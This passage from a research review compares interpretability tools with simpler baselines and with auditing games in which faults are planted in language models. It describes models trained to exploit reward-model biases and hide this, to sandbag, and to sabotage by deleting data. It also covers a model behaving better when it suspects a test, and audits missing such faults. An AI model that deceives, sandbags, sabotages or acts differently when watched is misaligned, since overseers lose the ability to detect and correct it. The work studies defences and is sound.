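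prompts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 325

A slightly more exact formula gives 329 prompts for each method. Analysts would therefore have to read about 660 graphs, which would take 660 to 1,320 hours at the speed Lindsey and colleagues describe.

Testing both methods on the same prompts can reduce the work. If 15 per cent of all prompts are explained only by the new method and 5 per cent only by the old one, about 155 prompts are enough. Different analysts should read the two graphs for each prompt, because someone who has read one graph may already know what to look for in the other. The team would have to retest the old method in any case, because the one-quarter estimate from 2025 has no defined set of prompts on which to test a newer method.

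## Comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones on practical tasks

Researchers can also measure whether an interpretability method helps with practical tasks, such as flagging harmful requests, steering a model's answers towards a topic or removing its dangerous knowledge. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that the field is making progress. In most of the large comparisons published in 2025, sparse autoencoders did not outperform simpler methods, which is partly why Google DeepMind stopped prioritising them.

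### Setting up a fair comparison

People should be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability. Every method should get the same labelled examples and about the same amount of tuning. The methods should include simple ones, such as prompting a language model to do the task or training a linear probe on the activations. The team trains on one set of examples, chooses settings on a second (the validation set) and runs the final test on a third. It should also test on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training examples, because a monitor will receive requests that its developers did not foresee.

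A separate validation set is especially important for dictionaries, because published collections contain many for the same model. Suppose ten dictionaries are equally good, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will on average score 1.5 points above its true level, so a team that uses the test set to pick it will report a gain that is due to chance.

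Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoided this by simulating a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on the validation set. They then measured what access to dictionaries adds:

gain from dictionaries = average test score with dictionaries among the options − average test score without them

The gain can be negative, because the method that does best in validation may do worse in the test.

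When a dictionary does worse than a baseline, the implications also depend on the baseline. A linear probe also reads activations, so if it outperforms a dictionary, that is evidence against dictionaries but not against looking inside models. If prompting works better than the dictionary, that suggests looking inside the model was unnecessary for that task.

### Classifying text with dictionary features

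Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their dictionary probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. A logistic regression is a classifier that computes a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs. They compared these probes with logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations and with four other standard classifiers. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

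With plenty of balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had hoped dictionaries would do better in harder conditions, where using a few meaningful features might keep a classifier from fitting noise in the data. They tried as few as 2 training examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Dictionaries did not improve results on average in any of these conditions.

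On eight tasks where the test data was distributed differently from the training data, dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### A success that depended on the baseline

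In 2024 an Anthropic team reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues got very different results. One reason they found was that Anthropic's probes used every token of a text, while their own used only the last. When they gave their dictionary probes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, those probes won far more often.

But the baseline still saw only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had covered the whole text by taking the highest value of each number in the activations. That works poorly, probably because a single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a stronger baseline, which learns one direction, *q*, for deciding which tokens matter and another, *v*, for what to read from them:

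weight of a token = exp(its activation · *q*) ÷ sum of exp(activation · *q*) over all tokens

score of the text = sum over all tokens of (weight × activation · *v*)

| Dictionary probes read | Baselines read | Tasks won by dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever does better in validation | Whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

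Dictionaries won almost nine times as often when they used the whole text, and a team that stopped at the second row could have truthfully reported that gain. More than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline also used the whole text.

### Harmful requests in a new disguise

For their test on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt and meant to get a model to comply. The shifted test set came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also contained harmless requests about harmful text, such as one to repeat a dangerous prompt in capitals.

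A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single dictionary feature did much worse. A dictionary probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The information the dictionaries discarded also mattered mainly on shifted data. Probes on the reconstructions lost only 0.002 AUC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on shifted ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the loss look negligible.

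The team had predicted the opposite result because it assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a probe limited to a few features would ignore accidental patterns. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should be expected to do better, because harmful intent may not break down into a few concepts, and a dictionary can have features for accidental patterns as easily as for relevant ones.

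Because the baseline already scored 0.999, this task could hardly show that dictionaries were better, though it could show that they were worse. Anyone setting a target as a gain over a baseline should run the baseline first and choose a harder task if the baseline already scores near the maximum.

### Detecting and steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on two tasks, using two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models. The tasks were detecting whether a text contains a given concept and making the model work that concept into its answers. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of dictionary features, and language models wrote the example texts. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

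For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the user's request and whether it was fluent:

steering score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This stops a method from scoring well by repeating the concept in nonsense. The average results were:

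| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining with a small set of added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
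| Dictionary feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Most of the dictionaries' shortfall in detection came from their feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a feature instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. If they had given labelled examples only to the other methods, faults in the descriptions would have looked like faults in the dictionary. But counting words did about as well as the feature chosen this way, so a high detection score here does not require access to the model.

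Better descriptions might not have improved steering, since features chosen with the examples steered slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionaries. Detection and steering therefore need separate targets.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the steering result. They matched dictionary features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. They also favoured features with a strong effect on the model's output. Features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* (a score of about 0.6), but less well than prompting.

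This shows that the published descriptions had hidden some useful features. It is still unclear whether dictionaries have caught up with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier paper and did not rerun it on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Their procedure also picks concepts that the dictionary already represents well, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it.

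Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline for steering, since developers train models to follow instructions. The unfairness doesn't matter to someone who only wants answers about baseball, but it does when instructions are unreliable, as they may be with a model that works against its users. A steering target meant for safety should use such cases.

Dictionaries have beaten the alternatives on at least one task similar to steering. Kantamneni and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that, when labelled examples were scarce, ablating dictionary features stopped a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for searching text) better than the baselines did. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because they involve simple concepts that a dictionary probably captures easily.

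### Whether better reconstruction makes dictionaries more useful

Teams that build dictionaries also need to know whether a new design is better than the last. *SAEBench* compares more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, using eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the dictionary in place |
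| Explanation score | Whether a language model can tell from a description which texts activate a feature |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to classify texts |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature fails on cases that a narrower feature has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its language stays French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating features for gender stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
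| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the features for one profession leaves classifiers for other professions intact |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |

Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better results on the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small set of general features has to work without the more specific ones. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed activations less well than two rival designs but did best on five of the eight measures. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, explanation scores and the amount of loss recovered generally rose, but absorption and the removal of spurious correlations got worse in most designs.

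*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a starker example from artificial data, where the true features are known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

The practical measures also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. The audit repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with the truth on artificial data. Two of the measures on which the Matryoshka design had scored best, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed several checks. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained dictionary were better.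 On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even with the standard 10 features ablated.

Matryoshka's lead on the other three measures is better evidence, but not conclusive. Chanin did not audit absorption and could not check RAVEL against known features. Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing scores across successive designs, including Matryoshka.

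The 113-dataset probing test was the most reliable practical measure in the audit. With five features per probe, an accuracy difference of only about 0.008 between two single runs is enough to be trustworthy. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 ablated features, the required difference is 0.083, almost as large as the score (0.094). But close variants of one design were hard to tell apart even with the probing test, and the reconstruction measures separated them far more clearly. This helps explain why teams keep using reconstruction error to guide small changes in training.

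A team with a new design could therefore set a target score on the 113 datasets, train each version from several random starts, and publish the score of logistic regression on raw activations beside its own. Without the logistic regression score, the team could show that its dictionaries had improved but not that anyone should use them. *SAEBench* keeps several tasks on which simpler methods outperform dictionaries, so that its tests cover diverse criteria.

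### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong tasks. In classification, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept at the start. A probe trained on that concept has an advantage because it reads the full activation, while a dictionary's reconstruction has lost some of the information. Unlike a probe, a dictionary can list concepts that nobody has named. It supplies thousands of candidates, which researchers can search for those that predict an outcome.

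Their main evidence is a study of what makes news headlines attract readers and how the two parties' speeches in the US Congress differ. The researchers trained a dictionary on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva led that study and also co-wrote the defence, so a comparison by an independent group would be valuable.

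A related study, closer to AI safety, used dictionaries to find what human raters reward in the data developers use to train chatbots. In some of the data, raters tended to prefer toxic responses and to mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might not have thought to test for either preference.

Peng and colleagues also cite attribution graphs, which researchers used to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Interventions supported this, but the finding did not come from a comparison with simpler methods, so it can't show that a dictionary was necessary.

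The sceptics' own work contains some evidence that interpretability methods help with discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected the data before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe win.

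Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels and was often correct. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels in a quarter of cases. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a feature revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space, and a simpler method again showed the same pattern.

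In both cases the researchers tried the simpler method after the dictionary had shown them what was wrong. The comparison shows that a simpler method can expose the fault, but not that people using that method would have noticed it without the dictionary. Most urgent safety tasks may also have known targets, which would make success at discovery matter less. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view, but they see many open questions in auditing and fairness where no one has named the relevant concept in advance.

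### How to score discovery

Discovery is measurable because researchers can check a proposed concept without using the dictionary that suggested it. Organisers could take a large set of chatbot responses that raters had accepted or rejected, and give competing teams half of it. With equal time and computing power, each team would submit 20 statements in plain language, such as "raters reject responses that mention environmental sustainability". Annotators who did not know which method produced each statement would then label the other half of the data for the concepts:

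discovery score = number of distinct statements that hold in the unseen half

About one in 20 worthless statements would pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Requiring a 0.25 per cent level for each statement keeps each team's risk of any false confirmation at about 5 per cent.

One rival team should have a language model read the responses and propose patterns. Another should train a linear probe and study the texts it scores highest. Neither should see the dictionary team's findings. To keep obvious statements out of the count, the organisers could ask several experts to write down their guesses beforehand and exclude any statement that matches one. The remaining statements would be true patterns that the experts had not thought to look for, which is close to what the defenders claim.

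This score has no known maximum, because nobody knows how many patterns the data contain. Organisers could set a maximum by planting ten faults in the data, such as a punctuation mark that appears only in rejected responses, and counting how many each team finds. But both versions measure discoveries about data. To measure discoveries about a model, organisers would have to plant the faults in the model itself, as in hidden-goal tests.

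## Planting problems in models and counting how many auditors find

Researchers can train a fault into a model, give the model to people or AI agents who do not know what the fault is, and count how many find it. Marks's proposed win rate for alignment auditing is one such score.

Early tests used trojans, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. In IARPA's programme, competing detectors had to distinguish models with a trojan from clean ones. Auditors of language models usually have a harder job, because they must also say what the fault is.

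### Designing the test

Organisers first choose what to plant. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) plants 14 habits, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Flattery shows up in any conversation, but the other two appear only with certain topics or users. Other tests plant a motive that explains many habits at once, or sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than the model could.

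There are two common ways to train a fault into a model, and *AuditBench* used both for each of 14 habits. It trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the habit, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. It then checked that each model had the habit and would not admit it when asked. Many did admit it at first, so it trained every model further not to, either weakly or strongly. With 14 habits, two ways of planting them and two strengths of this further training, the benchmark has 56 models.

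Human auditors differ in skill and can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Organisers can run an AI agent hundreds of times from the same starting point, but agents sometimes fail in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Time limits vary widely. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people 160 person-hours for one phase of a test at the UK AI Security Institute. An *AuditBench* agent must stop after writing 25,000 tokens.

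The grading rule can matter as much as the time limit. In *AuditBench*, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them matches the planted habit. An auditor with the list of 14 habits could name any ten and succeed 71 per cent of the time without examining the model. The list is now public, so future agents may have seen it in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, because it had no knowledge of the paper describing their planted fault.

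### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In the best-known test with human auditors, Anthropic planted a motive in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku by training it to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Developers often use reward models during training to score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge.

In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also acted on the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned the general motive and not just 47 separate habits.

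Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, through an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs), and failed despite extensive efforts.

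*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a researcher's monthly review of new papers, describes what each team used. Two of the successful teams had sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The third had no sparse autoencoders but could sample from the model freely. It succeeded with a black-box method, making the model begin its answer with words that suggested a private note about what not to mention.

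White-box tools were therefore enough to win the game but not necessary. The API team's failure is weak evidence that the tools help, since the other teams had several advantages over it. If one of the four teams had failed at random, it would have been the API team one time in four.

After the game, Anthropic compared eight techniques, already knowing the planted problem. One promising black-box method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This happened in only 1.2 per cent of samples, but an auditor who drew 100 samples would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing it.

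That method did not work in a replication. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes planting the same motive in Llama 3.3 70B. After researchers trained the model not to disclose the motive, the users it simulated revealed almost nothing. A black-box method's success on one model with a planted motive may thus depend on details of how researchers trained that model.

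### Reading the model or searching its training data

In Anthropic's comparison, the two most effective techniques were analysing the training data and examining dictionary features. A keyword search of the data works only if the auditor already knows what to search for. The auditor can learn this from features, because some features related to the motive were active even when the model was answering innocent questions.

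Later work raised doubts about how much the dictionary had revealed about the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that AI agents could solve the game with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The first dictionary may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, it would be much less useful for finding a fault that no document describes.

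The replication contains some contrary evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made dictionary for the ordinary Llama model, which had never been trained on the invented documents. One of the dictionary's 20 most active features responded wherever the model acted on a bias, for example by recommending a film for no reason or adding needless decimal places. The same feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the motive.

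### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced three agents. The first investigated the model from the game using conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the motive in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and a further agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would do about as well if someone could always recognise the right answer among them:

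chance that at least one of four succeeds = 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43 per cent

The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and 88 per cent of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third searched for unspecified faults through hundreds of conversations. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

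Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to the first agent's success. It also warns that the team had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than on a new problem.

The next test was whether an interpretability tool could help without the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English and was trained only on general text. In the typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found one that referred to known reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent for agents with the tool and less than 3 per cent for agents without it, even when those agents had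 other interpretability tools.

Here a white-box tool clearly beat the alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, which did not help. But the team trained the winning autoencoder at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for the planted motive, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. The output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

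The team also added a clause to the grading rules, because it found that the earlier rules gave too little credit to reports that established the motive from the model's internals. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the automatic grader until it agreed with them, and then left it unchanged for the full set of runs. The new clause is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that the new tool produces, so these success rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

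The benefit also depended on which training data the agents could search. The autoencoder raised success rates when they could search all of it, but not when they could search only the first-stage data. In the second case, agents found the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", without help from the autoencoder. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect oddities they had already noticed, and did not greatly increase the number of individual biases they found.

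### What AuditBench found with many planted faults

All those results come from a single planted motive. *AuditBench* covers 14 distinct habits across 56 models. Its auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The 896 attempts per set are enough to measure an average precisely for these models, but with only 14 habits, the averages could be quite different for another selection.

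The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each extra tool helped:

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
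| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for a tool and returns all the results at once. Without this helper, the agent used the same tools poorly. For example, it never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the attempts where that was available. The comparison therefore measures both how well the agent uses a tool and how much information the tool provides.

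The best tools were all black-box. Whether the white-box tools helped at all depended on how the team had trained the model:

| How the fault was planted | Training against admission | Average effect of five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

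The gains and losses roughly cancel out across the four groups. A team could have reported that interpretability helps auditors if it had tested only the first group, or the opposite if it had tested only the last, where no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools made a large difference for some faults, such as scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. In the easiest group, the agent identified this habit in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Another white-box tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), raised the count to 14, but two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools helped the agent identify the habit of praising Anthropic's researchers.

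Tools can also mislead an auditor or produce evidence that the auditor fails to use. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, the planted habit was to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have used this evidence, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

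### Training a model to report its own faults

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used planted faults both to build and to test a detector. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. They then trained an introspection adapter, a single small set of added parameters that makes any of these versions describe its own habit when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask that version what is unusual about itself.

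With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 per cent for the next-best method and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. *AuditBench* now reports 58.0 per cent for its best black-box tool, which would cut the adapter's lead to one point. The adapter does not explain any of the model's computation. It is hard to classify as white-box or black-box, because attaching it requires the model's parameters but the auditor then reads only text.

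The adapter was better at finding habits than the reason for them. On the replicated model from Anthropic's game, 16 of the 52 biases came out with the adapter and 2 without it. But the model's answers never mentioned the planted motive, which was to please reward models.

The adapter also often made a model report one of the habits used in training when it had none of them. *AuditBench* barely penalises these false reports, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and because every model in the benchmark has a planted fault.

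### False alarms and clean models

A developer who audits a new model does not know whether it has a fault at all. To judge an alarm, the developer needs two rates from earlier tests:

detection rate = faulty models flagged ÷ all faulty models

false-alarm rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models

Suppose an auditor detects 80 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, and that 5 per cent of all models have the fault. Of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty and the auditor flags 40 of them. The other 950 are clean, and the auditor flags 95 of those:

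share of alarms that are true = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) = 30 per cent

More than two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both sound good. Increasing the detection rate to 100 per cent would raise the share of true alarms to only 34 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent. Nobody knows what share of real models have a serious hidden fault, so a target should state the two rates and let readers apply their own estimate of how common such faults are.

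Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate only by including clean models in the test. The 2025 game had none, and Taylor and colleagues included some so that they could measure this rate. Their red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The three clean models could have harmless quirks, so an auditor could not assume that a model behaving oddly was sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each sandbagging model and 50 per cent or less for each clean one. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear.

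In the first phase, the blue team flagged all three clean models and one of the two faulty ones, so it classified one of the five models correctly. If the organisers had counted only faulty models found, the team would have scored 50 per cent, and it could have scored 100 per cent by flagging every model. Linear probes trained to detect deception did better than black-box methods on one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

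In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team now correctly judged 2 of 5 models. The researchers concluded that removing sandbagging is currently easier than detecting it.

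Researchers also need to train the clean models in a similar way to the faulty ones. If only the faulty models have had extra training, an auditor can score perfectly by detecting which models had it. White-box tools may be especially good at this, because extra training on a narrow subject leaves visible traces in a model's activations. The best control is a model that has had the same kind and amount of training on harmless material.

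Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came close to this in a test at Anthropic in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to damage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to avoid being caught. The test also included two clean models with extra training, one on internal company knowledge and the other on that knowledge plus documents about how Claude should behave. An automated tool called Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results.

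The researcher classified all five models correctly, whereas the automated audit alone exposed only one of the three models that committed sabotage. Scores for individual conversations had usually flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the tool obscured this evidence by averaging scores across thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A target for automated auditing should therefore specify how the system combines its evidence, since an average can hide a rare but serious act.

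The audit relied on behaviour and did not compare white-box with black-box tools. It was also too small to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. An auditor with a detection rate of 37 per cent would catch all three saboteurs about one time in 20, and one with a false-alarm rate of 78 per cent would clear both clean models about as often. An auditor would have to clear 29 clean models without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent.

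### Whether planted problems resemble natural ones

These rates are for planted faults, and critics of Marks's proposal doubted that success on them would carry over to natural faults. Planted faults may be easier to find for several reasons. One is that narrow training can leave a concentrated trace in a model's activations. *AuditBench* cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly better than agents that could only question the model. A fault that emerged gradually from many sources might leave no such trace.

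Synthetic documents may make the auditor's job easier still. Those in the 2025 game stated the root cause outright, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that the influences behind a natural fault may be more diffuse. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, which supports this concern. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some ways of getting a confession work only on models that researchers trained with documents or written instructions.

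Introspection adapters provide a more direct comparison. Researchers normally train the adapter on an original model, then use it to find faults added later, but a natural fault could already be in the original model. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two habits in the original model, the model reported them in 8 and 10 per cent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 per cent in the usual test. The adapter still worked, since the model reported neither habit without it, but the usual test would have overstated its success by a factor of more than two.

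The training method can also change which tool appears to work, as it did in *AuditBench*. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another study in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained models with planted faults, which the field calls model organisms. The paper proposes checking how natural such a model's activations are before relying on it in tests.

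Some planted faults, however, are based on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that the motive in Anthropic's game is realistic because models learn to exploit errors in their reward models, which contributes to their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their copy of the game's model, like the original, also acted on biases that they had left out of the second stage of training. They add that methods developed during the game later informed Anthropic's audits of real models.

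Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to attempts to restore its performance, which the planted models did not do.

The evidence therefore does not justify predicting a tool's success on natural faults by reducing its success rate on planted ones by a fixed amount. A tool that works on only one kind of planted model is unlikely to be reliable on natural faults, so the evidence supports testing on several kinds and reporting the results for each separately.

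Developers could also build tests from natural faults that they have already explained. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic traced this to faulty training data. A developer could keep such a version and give it to auditors who have not heard about the fault, along with a later version without it. There would be few such cases, and success rates on them would probably still be too optimistic because existing methods had already explained every fault.

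## Measuring what interpretability adds in audits of released models

When a developer audits a model before release, or investigates one that has misbehaved, nobody has a list of the model's faults, so auditors cannot calculate a success rate as they can with planted faults. They can instead record, for each case, whether white-box work revealed a problem that the model's behaviour and written reasoning had not, confirmed an existing suspicion, or explained a problem that people could already see. Anthropic's reports on its own models contain detailed examples of all three.

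### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. One test used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as the model deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved worse if it had treated the situation as real.

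Both the model's behaviour and its internals had shown signs of this problem. During training, the model said more and more often in its transcripts that it was being tested. A sparse autoencoder also showed that features for fake or fictional content had become more active on such tests. Outside testers raised a similar concern based on behaviour alone. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

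White-box access let Anthropic suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Its researchers chose 14 directions in activation space. Ten were dictionary features, and four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. The most effective direction raised misbehaviour from 0 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent, while most of the others gave rates between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering against ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was probably not a side effect of disturbing the model.

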